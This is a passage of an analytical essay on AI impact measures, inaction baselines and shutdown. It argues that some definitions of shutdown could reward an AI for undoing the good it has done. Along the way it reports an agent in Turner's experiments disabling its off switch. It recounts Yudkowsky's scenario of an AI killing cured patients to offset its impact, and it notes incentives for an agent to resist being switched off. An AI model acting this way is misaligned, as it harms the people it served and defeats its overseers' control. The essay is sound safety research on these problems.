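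Lindner and colleagues think this omission is hard to avoid. People usually want a task done for the sake of its consequences, but a designer can only write down a few of them, and the rest get a reward of zero. The agent is then penalized for causing those consequences and gets no reward for them. In 2021 they called offsetting an unsolved problem and asked for a new baseline that would allow desirable offsetting and prevent the rest.

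Recent designs have tended to keep comparing outcomes one action at a time. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, chose the stepwise baseline because they didn't want penalties to accumulate for a single action, and because an agent that does nothing should receive no penalty. Their agent moves among large water vats, some with a person trapped inside, and can free the person only by smashing the vat. They made the penalty decrease-only because they wanted to punish harm rather than change itself. The agent of Turner and colleagues disabled its off switch under the same combination of a stepwise baseline and a decrease-only penalty, but the vat environment has no off switch.

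Tong and colleagues' results also show the limits of the stepwise baseline, which removes the motive to undo a rescue but doesn't supply a motive to carry one out. In one layout, the agent smashed the vat in its path and freed the person in 98.7% of cases because that was the shortest route to its goal. The figure fell to 0.3% with the side-effect penalty added, then rose to 99.8% once they added a separate reward for the trapped person's prospects.

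*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also uses attainable utility, and compares the agent's beliefs after a move with what they would be if the world stayed exactly as it is. This is meant to discourage moves that permanently remove options, including the option of switching the agent off. Of the design's five goals, low impact ranks fourth and the task ranks last. If a fixed baseline replaced this comparison, the task reward could do very little to protect a good effect, because the weights make a sizeable impact outweigh any task reward.

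The per-action comparison also suits people who have to price an agent's actions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats an action as having side effects if, compared with a null action, it changes the probabilities for some listed part of the outside world, such as a ledger or a database, and the agent cannot reverse the change freely and at once. This includes payments and sent emails but excludes the agent's private reasoning.

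*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the world without the agent for another purpose, to set a threshold for performance. The threshold is how good things would be, by the designer's own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below it is detrimental, and performance far enough below it is catastrophic. They need this threshold because falling short of the best possible result may be harmless. An agent that leaves the world better than it would have been has nothing to undo, but only because the definition compares how good the two worlds are rather than how much they differ.

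### From a penalty to a definition of shutdown

The vase agent seems to be in much the same position as the AI that ran the clinics. Each is compared with a fixed baseline and penalized for a good effect as long as the effect lasts. This comparison rests on reasoning from the definitions, and no experiment described here has tested it. In the off-switch tests, shutdown ended the episode, so nobody scored an agent on the state of the world after telling it to stop. Such reasoning can also go wrong. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said he once worked out on paper how relative reachability would handle an example and later found that he had overlooked part of the definition.

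Take an effect that brings in ρ points of task reward per step while it lasts and adds δ to the deviation. If the agent keeps the effect, it receives

ρ − βδ

per step. If it undoes the effect, it receives 0, leaving aside the effort. So it keeps the effect when ρ is greater than βδ. With ρ = 1 and δ = 0.04, the agent keeps the effect at β = 10, where it nets 0.6 a step, and undoes it at β = 30, where it would lose 0.2. A designer who doesn't like the outcome can lower β or pay more for the effect.

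When the shutdown signal arrives, the task ends and ρ falls to zero, leaving −βδ, which is negative for every positive β. Lowering β no longer helps because there is no task reward to outweigh the penalty. Under a running penalty, the task reward can give the system a reason to preserve the good effects. If the system is trained to satisfy an outcome-based definition of shutdown with the initial inaction baseline, it loses that reason when it is told to stop.

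The vase agent was in this position before the episode ended. It received its 50 points once, at the rescue, and from then on ρ was zero. This is why none of the β values tried, from 0.1 to 300, worked for the discounted reachability penalties. The remaining steps of the episode are a fair model of the period after a shutdown signal, although Krakovna and colleagues didn't design them as one. If they had rewarded the agent at every step for an intact vase, the fix they suggested in 2020, the model would have fitted the clinics before the signal but not after it.

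Shutdown definitions differ from side-effect penalties in two further ways. A definition of shutdown has a tolerance, so the system can leave small effects alone, whereas the penalty applies to every deviation it can measure. But an agent under a running penalty can take it into account before acting, and may decide against a large change. The clinic AI isn't penalized for its effects during its 30 days of work. Unless it plans for the signal in advance, nothing in the definition discourages it from building up a large residue.

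Removing the task reward doesn't always lead an agent to try to undo earlier effects. In experiments for *RLVP* (2026), a study of how to train agents with penalties for particular acts, agents that received only the penalty and no reward for the outcome stopped acting, and task success dropped to zero on every random seed. Those agents could avoid every penalty by doing nothing, whereas the vase agent's penalty depended on the state of the world and would continue even if it did nothing.

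The stepwise baseline behaves like the first kind of penalty. After the signal, it would lead the clinic AI to much the same result as the future inaction baseline, with the patients safe and the valve left open.

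## Undoing the good the system did

Yudkowsky's *low impact* gives a stark example of an AI undoing its own good work. Asked to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible, the AI cures it and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths where it was. His talk slides, *AI Alignment*, reduce the story to one patient, whom the AI cures but who then has to die anyway. The penalty on the slide adds up how far everything in the world is from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. If the patient lives, her atoms end up far from where they would be if she had died, so her survival adds to the penalty, and the formula has no term for her health.

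The AI in these stories kills while it is still working, but an AI that must match the initial inaction baseline after a shutdown signal has the same motive to kill.

### What the task was for

People who ask for a cure for cancer want fewer deaths. Yudkowsky calls such effects allowed consequences, because they are implicit in the task and the AI should not prevent them. Killing the cured patients would be an offsetting action that cancels the point of the plan. If the task is to paint every car pink, the owners will notice, and nobody wants the AI to obscure their vision to prevent that. Allowed consequences can also be much larger. People might use one AI to make it less likely that a hostile AI ever takes over. Lowering that risk would make the world vastly different from the world without the AI, so an AI that minimized differences might choose the version of the plan least likely to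 succeed, or raise the risk again afterwards.

The obvious patch is to exempt everything that follows from completing the task. Yudkowsky objects that this allows too much. If the AI painted the cars with pink nanomachines that copy themselves, the exemption would cover their spread as well as the owners' surprise. The main difference between these effects seems to be that people are fine with the surprise and not with the spread. A measure of impact was attractive because it looked simpler than a measure of what is good, and a designer who has to sort effects into acceptable and unacceptable loses that advantage.

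In the same entry, *low impact*, Yudkowsky considers a neutral substitute. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to people seeing a pink car, and few lead to machinery that replicates, so perhaps only effects that are unusual for the task should count. A nuclear plant is an awkward case for this rule because people want an AI that shuts one down to err on the side of releasing no radioactivity, not to aim for the typical amount. Yudkowsky leaves open whether some other neutral rule would work. He classes a fall in hospitals' income after a cancer cure as harmless. That seems right, but the staff of a hospital that had to close might disagree, and the size of the effect doesn't determine who is right.

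### Means and consequences

Lindner and colleagues propose a criterion that appears to need no such sorting, because it depends only on an effect's place in the plan. The AI should undo what was merely a means to its task, such as a door it opened on the way to the shop, and leave alone the consequences of completing the task, such as a vase that is still whole. Under this criterion, the AI that cured cancer must leave the death rate alone, which is right. The nanomachines are less clear, because they are both the means of painting and the paint that covers the finished car. They count purely as a means only if the designer describes the finished task as just "the car is pink".

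Other effects are even harder to sort. Suppose a council asks an AI to bring clean water to a mountain village. The AI builds a road up the hill for its drill and digs a well, and people stop getting sick. While surveying, it notices that the school roof is about to collapse and props it up. Then the council tells it to stop.

Nobody asked the AI to prop up the roof, and doing so was neither a step toward the water nor a consequence of there being a well, so the criterion doesn't settle whether to undo it. If the AI had to undo everything except the consequences of its task, it would bring the roof down. If it had to undo only the means, it would leave the roof alone, but it would also leave any accidental damage unrepaired, such as a chapel wall it cracked in passing. Lindner and colleagues accept that side effects can be positive, neutral or negative, and they argue that current deviation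 measures still need some notion of an effect's value, so they too end up asking the designer for value judgements.

The criterion protects the well because it is a consequence of the task. But suppose the well lowers the groundwater and dries up a spring that feeds an orchard farther down the valley. The villagers want to keep the well, and the orchard's owner wants it filled in. The criterion favours the villagers because the council asked for a well, but that has little bearing on whose claim is better.

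If the AI should undo whatever was a means, it should tear up the road, even though an ambulance now uses it and the villagers might miss it more than the well. The road started out like the open door, but its role changed when other people began using it, and the AI's original plan contains no information about that use.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested rewarding the AI in every state where its task is complete, so that it would lose reward by filling in the well. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to protect the well may also be large enough to make the AI ignore the orchard. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. And an AI that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to stop people from shutting it down, which makes the suggestion a poor way to fix a definition of shutdown.

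### Whether taking back a benefit is a harm

One could instead ask whether undoing an effect would harm anyone. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Let U(*a*) be how well off she is after the action the agent took, and U(*ā*) how well off she would have been if the agent had taken some default action instead. Then

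harm = expected value of max{0, U(*ā*) − U(*a*)}.

Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The formula uses an expected value because nobody can be certain how the default would have turned out.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A safe treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but half of the people the risky treatment kills would have recovered without it. If a life counts as 1, the risky treatment does 0.1 of harm per patient on average, and the safe one does none.

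Suppose the AI has cured one patient of a fatal cancer, and her state counts as 1 if she is alive and 0 if she is dead. After the shutdown signal, the AI can leave her alone or kill her to return the world to the initial inaction baseline.

| After the signal, the AI | Compared with never having run | Compared with stopping at the signal |
|---|---|---|
| leaves her alone | benefit of 1 | no harm or benefit |
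| kills her | no harm or benefit | harm of 1 |

Only the default differs between the two columns; the killing is the same event. If she would have died in March without the AI and it kills her in June, a finer-grained measure of well-being would even credit the AI with three months of her life. Richens and colleagues suggest making agents avoid harm by subtracting λ times the harm from their score, where λ is a weight the designer picks. If the default is that the AI never ran, the harm of killing her is zero, so no value of λ adds any protection.

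The formula doesn't determine which default to use. The appendices of *Counterfactual harm* leave that choice to the user, and their examples suggest that people base it on what one person owes another. A doctor who ignores the guidelines and leaves a patient untreated harms her, because the default is treatment, but a bystander with no duty of care doesn't harm her by leaving her untreated, because the default is to do nothing. Similarly, Alice doesn't harm Bob by failing to give him golf clubs, unless she is the clerk in the golf shop and he has already paid for them.

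For the cured patient, stopping at the signal seems the natural default, because the action being judged is the killing, and without it she lives. The killing counts as harmless only if one judges it and the cure as a single action. A lifeguard who rescued a swimmer on Monday and drowned him on Friday could not defend himself that way. But this default, like the future inaction baseline, does not count the leak in the clinics as a harm. To count it, one has to make closing the valve the default, just as a doctor's duty to treat makes treatment the default.

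We can also count the killing as a harm while keeping the AI that never ran as the default. Suppose Alice steals a dollar from Bob, and this stops Eve, a more effective thief, from stealing two. Bob ends up a dollar better off than if Alice had stayed at home, but she still seems to have harmed him. Richens and colleagues get this result by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. They hold it fixed that Eve steals nothing and ask how Bob would have fared without Alice. We can treat the cancer the same way. If we hold it fixed that the tumour is gone, the patient would have lived without the AI, so the killing harms her. But Richens and colleagues also describe a case with the same causal structure, in which Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, and there they think the effect on Eve should count. So somebody has to decide which effects to hold fixed as well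 as choose the default.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants a rebel group was about to massacre. The refugees would have died anyway, but the drone still seems to have harmed them. The cured patient is in a similar position, since she would have died of cancer without the cure. But the definition doesn't settle whether her default is the well-being of a healthy woman or of a woman with terminal cancer, and killing her counts as harm only if it is that of a healthy woman. Beckers and colleagues regard this openness as an advantage, because they can model disputes about harm as disagreements about the default, such as when a family and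 a hospital disagree over whether a missed tumour harmed a patient.

### Withdrawing help

Killing a healthy woman is an extreme way of taking back a benefit, and much of the good an AI does is less permanent than a cure. If an AI runs a patient's ventilator, the patient may die when the AI stops, so even a purely process-based shutdown can take away a benefit. Philosophers disagree about whether withdrawing help like this is doing harm or only allowing it.

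McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), held that some withdrawals of aid do harm and others only allow it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, the difference depends on who provided the aid, whether it needs anything more from the provider, and whether it has taken effect yet. People who withdraw their own aid merely allow the harm if the aid still needs something from them or has not yet started to work. For example, if a man learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a poor village, and he phones to stop it, he allows those deaths. But if someone jumps from a burning building and an enemy whips away the self-standing net a firefighter had set up, the enemy kills the jumper.

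On this view, the AI that turns off the ventilator allows a death, because the ventilator still depends on the AI, whereas reversing a cure is killing, because the cure no longer depends on anyone's help. But McMahan also thinks it matters whose resources the aid uses, and the AI probably doesn't own the ventilator or the electricity. He accepts, though, that one person can withdraw aid on another's behalf, which might cover an AI acting for a hospital.

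Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, suspect that McMahan calls some withdrawals "letting die" because he approves of them. On their account, you let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision. Switching off a ventilator changes what was going to happen, so it causes the death no matter who owns the machine. They do not conclude that switching it off is wrong, and they find it absurd to think that you may never withdraw aid you were free not to give.

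This is probably the best argument for letting an AI take its benefits back. If its owners had no duty to build it, they can hardly have a duty to leave its good works in place. But the argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because Persson and Savulescu mostly have in mind a patient who dies of the disease that the aid was holding off. A cured patient no longer has that disease, so the AI would have to introduce a new cause of death. They discuss one case of this kind, in which switching off a machine kills a patient through shock, and they judge it permissible. However, that patient would have slipped into a final coma at the same moment anyway, so he lost nothing, while a cured patient might lose decades of life.

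The same verdict about the cured patient follows from a more permissive theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rickless treats removing a safety net as allowing harm, and thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement of the burning building. But he doesn't treat opening a trapdoor under a man with a noose around his neck as allowing harm, because no threat to the man was under way until the trapdoor opened. The cured patient is in the same position as that man. The objection to killing her also doesn't depend on the distinction between doing and allowing. McMahan himself found it hard to believe that how an agent brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome, and the outcome of killing her is the loss of the rest of her life.

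### Balancing the books

In the death-rate version of the story, the AI balances the total number of deaths by killing people other than those it saved. This resembles a driver paying to remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as her car emits. *Offsetting Harm* (Deigan, 2021) tries to explain why the driver's offsetting can be acceptable, and its explanation rules out the AI's.

Deigan imagines a machine that is about to give an innocent person a painful zap. The more weight there is on the machine's scale, the worse the zap, and the scale holds seven pounds. A bystander puts her red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one-pound weight off, because she prefers the blue one. The total stays the same, and she seems to have done nothing wrong. In a second case, a bystander prevents the machine's owner from zapping the victim, then zaps the victim herself at the same voltage. The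 victim feels the same pain he would have felt anyway, but her behaviour seems plainly impermissible.

Deigan's explanation is that each harm needs its own account, and nobody may make a positive net contribution to any of them. Swapping the weights adds to a zap and takes the same amount away, so the net contribution is zero. The bystander who herself zaps the victim has prevented one harm but is wholly responsible for another. The same is true of an AI that cures a woman and then kills her, or one that kills strangers to keep the statistics level. A deviation measure that records only totals combines these separate accounts, treating deaths as if they mixed like gases in the atmosphere.

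Deigan's rule is also one-sided, since it can require people to cancel harm they have added to but never requires them to cancel good. A distance from a baseline, by contrast, is the same in both directions. Deigan admits that the rule has a weak spot. Someone might say that the bystander's own zap violates the victim's autonomy, but the victim is no worse off, and the two zaps can be identical, so it is unclear why his autonomy should depend on which one he gets. Anyone who wants to defend curing and then killing could use this point, but would then have to defend the bystander as well.

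### What people build on a change

These arguments against killing the patient apply even an hour after the cure, but another reason against reversal grows stronger with time. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions based on it. They think that even an unwanted reversal may not be too bad if it comes quickly.

Suppose that before the AI built the mountain road, a ferry took the villagers across a river to the hospital 5 times a week. The road allows 20 trips a week. In the first week the ferry is still running, so if the AI tears up the road, the village is back to 5 trips. After a year the ferry has closed for lack of passengers, so tearing up the road would leave the village with no trips.

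| What happens to the road | Trips a week | Deviation from the world without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | 20 | 15 |
| The AI removes it in the first week | 5 | 0 |
| The AI removes it after a year | 0 | 5 |

Removing the road after a year brings the world closer to the baseline by this measure, cutting the deviation from 15 to 5. But it leaves the villagers with no way to reach the hospital, which is worse than if the AI had never come. All of the damage comes from removing the road. To close the remaining gap, the AI would have to revive the ferry, whose crew may have moved away.

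People's reliance on a benefit can't be the whole objection to reversing it. A woman whom the AI cured an hour ago has made no plans yet, but killing her would be just as wrong as if she had. Appealing to reliance can also protect the wrong things, such as stolen goods that a thief has made plans to use.

### Gains that ought to go back

In *On Harming and Killing*, a reply to Persson and Savulescu and other critics, McMahan (2005) considers a poor man who steals a wallet containing a million dollars. If the owner tackles him and gets it back at once, she only lets him remain poor. If she takes the money back after he has lived as a rich man for a couple of years, she makes him poor. McMahan then imagines a man who gets a kidney by having it taken from someone by force, and who lives with it for a considerable time. Taking it back would be killing him, because by then he no longer counts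 as depending on its owner for continuing aid. McMahan reports that most people still believe the owner may take it back.

So a rightful claim can survive a long delay, and in this case people think it justifies a killing. That is a serious argument for the initial inaction baseline. Suppose the AI paid for the village well by emptying strangers' pension accounts. Under the future inaction baseline, which starts after the theft, returning the money would count as a deviation. In the initial inaction baseline, the money is still in the accounts. Likewise, if the AI won a contract for one company by forging a rival's safety record, the rival might have the contract in the initial inaction baseline but not in the future one.

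The pensioners have a claim to their money, though, but not to the well's removal. The council could repay them with interest and keep the well, which would still count as a deviation. The pensioners could also decide to let the village keep the money, and a comparison of worlds doesn't account for that decision. Returning the stolen kidney would kill the thief, whereas returning stolen money rarely kills anyone. The thief's guilt probably matters too. If an AI had stolen the kidney and surgeons had given it to a patient who knew nothing of the theft, taking it back would be much harder to defend.

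Other benefits are objectionable because nobody consented to them. Suppose an AI puts a mild antidepressant in a town's water. People feel better, but they are entitled to demand that it stop, and stopping is nearly all the reversal they need. A harder case is an AI that saves a patient's life with an operation she refused. The AI wronged her, but she never asked to die, so killing her would wrong her again. Deigan observes that even if you were indifferent between no zap and a zap with $200, someone who swapped one for the other without your permission might still violate your autonomy. Swapping them back without permission seems objectionable for the same reason.

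Asking people is less reliable when the benefit has changed how they answer. The town might vote to keep the antidepressant because it has made everyone more agreeable, and voters may approve of whatever an AI did if it has spent a year persuading them. The initial inaction baseline has an advantage in these cases because it describes people as they would have been without the AI's influence. For the drug, a less drastic remedy is to stop the dosing, wait for the effect to wear off and then hold the vote. It is much less clear how anyone could remove the effect of a year of persuasion before a vote.

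## Cleanup that people want

People want an AI to undo some of its effects, such as a leak it has started or a door it has left open. Dropping every duty to undo would be the simplest way to keep the AI from reversing its good work, such as the cured patients and the village road, but it would also remove the duty to clean up the effects people want undone.

### An open door and a vase

In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' paper on future tasks, the agent's task is to go to the store. It starts at the house, with the door closed and a vase inside, and has to open the door to leave. The vase is still intact when the agent gets outside, but if it goes to the store without closing the door, wind knocks the vase over and breaks it. Closing the door first keeps the vase intact and delays the agent's arrival by one step.

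Closing the door is a form of offsetting that the owner wants. The baseline determines whether a side-effect penalty gives the agent a reason to close it.

The simplest form of the stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so it misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is still whole. When the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage.

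Designers deal with this by adding inaction rollouts. After each action, a model of the environment predicts two futures. One starts from the world after the action, and the other from the world if the agent had done nothing at that step. In both, the agent does nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage when it lets go.

The table applies this to the shopping trip, assuming that a broken vase is a loss of 10 points, that the measure counts only losses, and that the door's position doesn't matter in itself.

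| Baseline | Cost of opening the door | Further cost if it stays open | Further cost if the agent closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial inaction, no rollouts | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent loses 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because the vase would break if it did nothing more, and it never gets those points back. One step later, a broken vase is already the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The total penalty is 10 whether or not the agent closes the door, and closing it takes an extra step, so the agent leaves it open. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door adds another 10-point penalty, because an intact vase now departs from the default.

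In the initial inaction baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact. The agent is penalized only if the vase breaks, so it has a reason to close the door.

Better rollouts would not solve the problem. Lindner and colleagues criticize rollouts in which the agent can do nothing after its current action, since an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. They suggest predicting what the agent would do under its own current policy instead. An agent whose policy was to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. But once outside, it could save a step by walking off without closing the door, and the broken vase would again be the default under the stepwise baseline. Stuart Armstrong, commenting on a 2020 post in which Krakovna discusses the same example, called the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent, meaning roughly that the plan that looks best at the start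 no longer looks best partway through.

### What the trade-off is

That post, which Krakovna published under the name Vika, also contains the red-light example, in which an agent accelerates toward a pedestrian and then has no reason to brake. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to brake, because in that baseline the car never sets off and nobody gets hurt. Braking offsets the earlier acceleration, just as closing the door offsets opening it.

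Krakovna draws a trade-off from these cases. Under the stepwise baseline, each change becomes part of the baseline as soon as the agent has made it, so the agent leaves a rescued vase off the conveyor belt but also leaves the door open. Under the initial inaction baseline, a delayed effect still counts as a change after the agent has set it in motion, so the agent has a reason to prevent the damage. The rescued vase still counts too, so the agent also has a reason to put it back on the belt. Neither baseline distinguishes a means to the task, such as opening the door, from the task itself, such as rescuing the vase.

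In the comments, Armstrong argued that the agent needs to know more about what its effects mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more. Measures based on options do this, because hitting the pedestrian closes off more options than startling the pigeon. These measures determine how strong the agent's reason to undo an effect is, but people may still want to keep a large effect.

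Another commenter proposed comparing the results of each action with the current state of the world. By that standard, hitting a pedestrian is a much bigger change than braking. Alex Turner, who had led the work on attainable utility, liked the idea but thought it would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that could stay on would count being switched off as a huge change.

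Setting the baseline at the start also helps only if doing nothing was safe then. Lindner and colleagues give the case of an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the AI had never acted, the car would probably have crashed, so the initial inaction baseline includes a crash.

### Stopping halfway

Suppose the owner tells the shopping agent to stop just after it has opened the door. Under the future inaction baseline, the broken vase is part of the default, like the leak in the clinics. So the agent counts as stopped if it stands still on the doorstep, while closing the door counts as a deviation.

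Here, the initial inaction baseline correctly requires the agent to close the door. But if the signal comes an hour later, when the groceries are in the fridge, the same baseline requires the agent to take them back to the store.

The timing of the signal also matters because the order to stop can cause the breakage. If the owner had waited one more step, an agent that was going to close the door would have closed it. Many plans, such as surgical operations and repairs to a gas main, are harmless only if someone finishes them.

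Some researchers therefore want impact measures to be "shutdown-safe", meaning that the measures should penalize any plan that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. Juggling live bombs, for example, may be low impact if the juggler is good enough and no one can interrupt. When a plan is safe only once complete, an ordinary mistake in a single step can also do as much damage as an interruption.

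### Calling a plan off

Yudkowsky proposed a related property in *Abortable plans*, the entry with the self-copying nanomachines that paint a car pink and may keep running after the AI shuts down. An AI with an abort button would have built the machines differently from the start, so that an abort order at any time would make all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves with as little further action by the AI as possible.

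The difference between the two properties is easier to see in symbols. Let D(*k*, *x*) be the total effect on the world if the agent carries out the first *k* steps of its plan and then does *x*. A plan is shutdown-safe if

D(*k*, nothing) ≤ tolerance, for every *k*,

and abortable if

D(*k*, abort procedure) ≤ tolerance, for every *k*.

The shopping trip isn't shutdown-safe, because the vase breaks if the agent halts on the doorstep. It is abortable up to that point, because the agent can abort by closing the door. A spring that closed the door automatically would make this part of the trip shutdown-safe as well. Similarly, cutting a car's controls on a motorway is dangerous, but pulling over is usually safe.

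An AI that is told to abort still has something to do after the order, unlike one that is told to shut down. It may also need to have prepared. An AI can obey a shutdown order it never prepared for, but it may be unable to obey an abort order unless it chose a plan with an exit at every step.

When machines copy themselves, cleanup has to be almost perfect. Suppose their number doubles every hour, so that one machine becomes about a million in 20 hours. If the self-destruct order fails in one machine in a million, about one survives, and 20 hours later there are about a million again. It would be safer for the machines to stop unless they keep receiving a signal from the AI, because suspending the AI would then stop them too. This reverses Lu's example of a program that starts a task when the signal from its agent stops.

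Abortability also doesn't determine which effects the AI should undo. Yudkowsky requires the completed part of the plan and the abort to have minimum impact when combined. That works for a half-painted car, because few owners would want to keep it that way. But an AI might have cured half the patients in a ward when the abort order arrives. If "minimum impact" means little difference from a world where the AI never started, the AI would have to reverse those cures. Abortability therefore works better for a plan's tools and preparations than for its benefits.

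### Robots that learned to reset

Engineers have built agents that undo their own work, mostly for practical reasons. A robot learning by trial and error has to start each attempt from roughly the same position, and a person usually has to put everything back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to return to the start themselves. Each robot learned a forward policy for the task and a reset policy for undoing it.

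The reset policy also worked as a safety check. Before the robot took an action, the software estimated how well the reset policy would do afterwards. In the simplest setting, this estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the robot didn't take the action, and the reset policy took over. If the reset policy failed a set number of times in a row, the software triggered a "hard" reset, the simulated equivalent of a person stepping in.

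In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a task where a robot arm pushed a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets. For a simulated cheetah running on a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues name two limitations. The robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach.

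A reset policy is meant to restore the starting state, so it undoes successes as well as failures. In one task, a robot learning to catch a ball in a cup had to get the ball out after each catch so that it could practice again. A robot that had finished a real job would usually have no such reason to undo it.

### Undo in cloud repair

Language-model agents now change files, databases and live services, and some have undo mechanisms. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs failures in cloud services. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes repairs that make things worse. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything, and never at the same time.

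Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs at most 20 commands, and each change goes onto a stack together with the state before it. Afterwards, the system calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and lost capacity. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, the undo agent undoes the changes, starting with the most recent. Otherwise, the repair stays.

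For example, suppose severity starts at 15. If a repair raises it to 22 and then lowers it to 11, the system keeps the repair. If a repair raises it to 24 and then to 30, the system undoes the repair, and severity returns to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that, between repairs, severity never rises above its level when the system detected the failure. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make this assumption more realistic, the system rejects commands it can't undo or changes them into ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

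The researchers tested the system on 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark and 18 from ITBench. With GPT-4o, it solved nine from each, or 69.2% of the AIOpsLab problems and 50% of the ITBench problems. The next best agents solved 46.2% and 9.2%. The researchers also compared three versions of their system on the AIOpsLab problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
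| Undo a failed repair, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempt. Thirteen is a small number of problems, though, and GPT-4o is an old model. The system also had an artificial advantage in eight ITBench problems, because restarting the affected components made the faults disappear, which might not happen with a real fault.

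This system checks whether the service is in worse condition than before the repair, rather than whether it is different, so it doesn't undo successful repairs, even ones that change a great deal. However, someone has to specify what counts as worse. That is feasible for a cloud service, which has alerts and service agreements, but much harder for a town or a household.

The repairs are abortable but not always shutdown-safe. In another example from the paper, severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. If an operator cut off all four agents at the peak, severity would stay at 18. The limit of 20 commands keeps this risky period short. An operator who wanted a clean stop would have to let the current repair finish or leave the undo agent running.

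Other systems rewind the agent's work as a whole. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's working context and project files before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a short summary of what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this worked better than carrying on from the current state, restarting from the beginning with notes, or having a safety model review each action, with both GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

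A system can also plan its cleanup in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step when it sets up a task and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. This is close to an abortable plan, because the system prepares a way to back out before it starts.

Rollback mechanisms are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found one of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

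### Restoring too much

Chen and colleagues avoid conflicting edits by letting only one agent make changes at a time. Outside a test, people keep working after the agent has acted. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested what happens to other people's work when someone undoes the agent's. An agent edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, the restored file matched the original exactly, so the other writer's change was lost.

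Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Undoing the agent's work in a database could also erase other people's work. If someone had added a row to a table the agent created, removing the table erased that row too. In Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, going back one step removed a colleague's later change and left the agent's in place.

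Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery should check whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work has survived. An inspector who measured only the distance from the starting state would give the restored file a perfect score. The initial inaction baseline does better in principle, because the colleague would probably have written the paragraph anyway. But the system then has to work out what the colleague would have written if the agent had never touched the file.

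### Not knowing what there is to undo

An agent can also lose track of its own effects. Suppose it renews a subscription, the payment goes through, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it charges the customer twice. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) recreated this kind of failure in 12 business workflows. They ran 2,880 pairs of trials with two small open-weight models, introducing the fault in only one run of each pair.

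The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. When an agent could complete a task without the fault, it succeeded with the fault only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of their trials. The researchers tried attaching a unique key to each request so that a server could recognise a repeat. On the three services that supported these keys, the agents recovered every time they were capable of the task and produced no duplicates. Newer commercial models were also much better at completing tasks than at recovering from faults.

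A shutdown signal could arrive while an agent is waiting for confirmation of a payment, when it doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. If it requests a refund and the payment never went through, it may create a new error. It has to check the account first, so it still needs access after the signal.

### What an undo cannot reach

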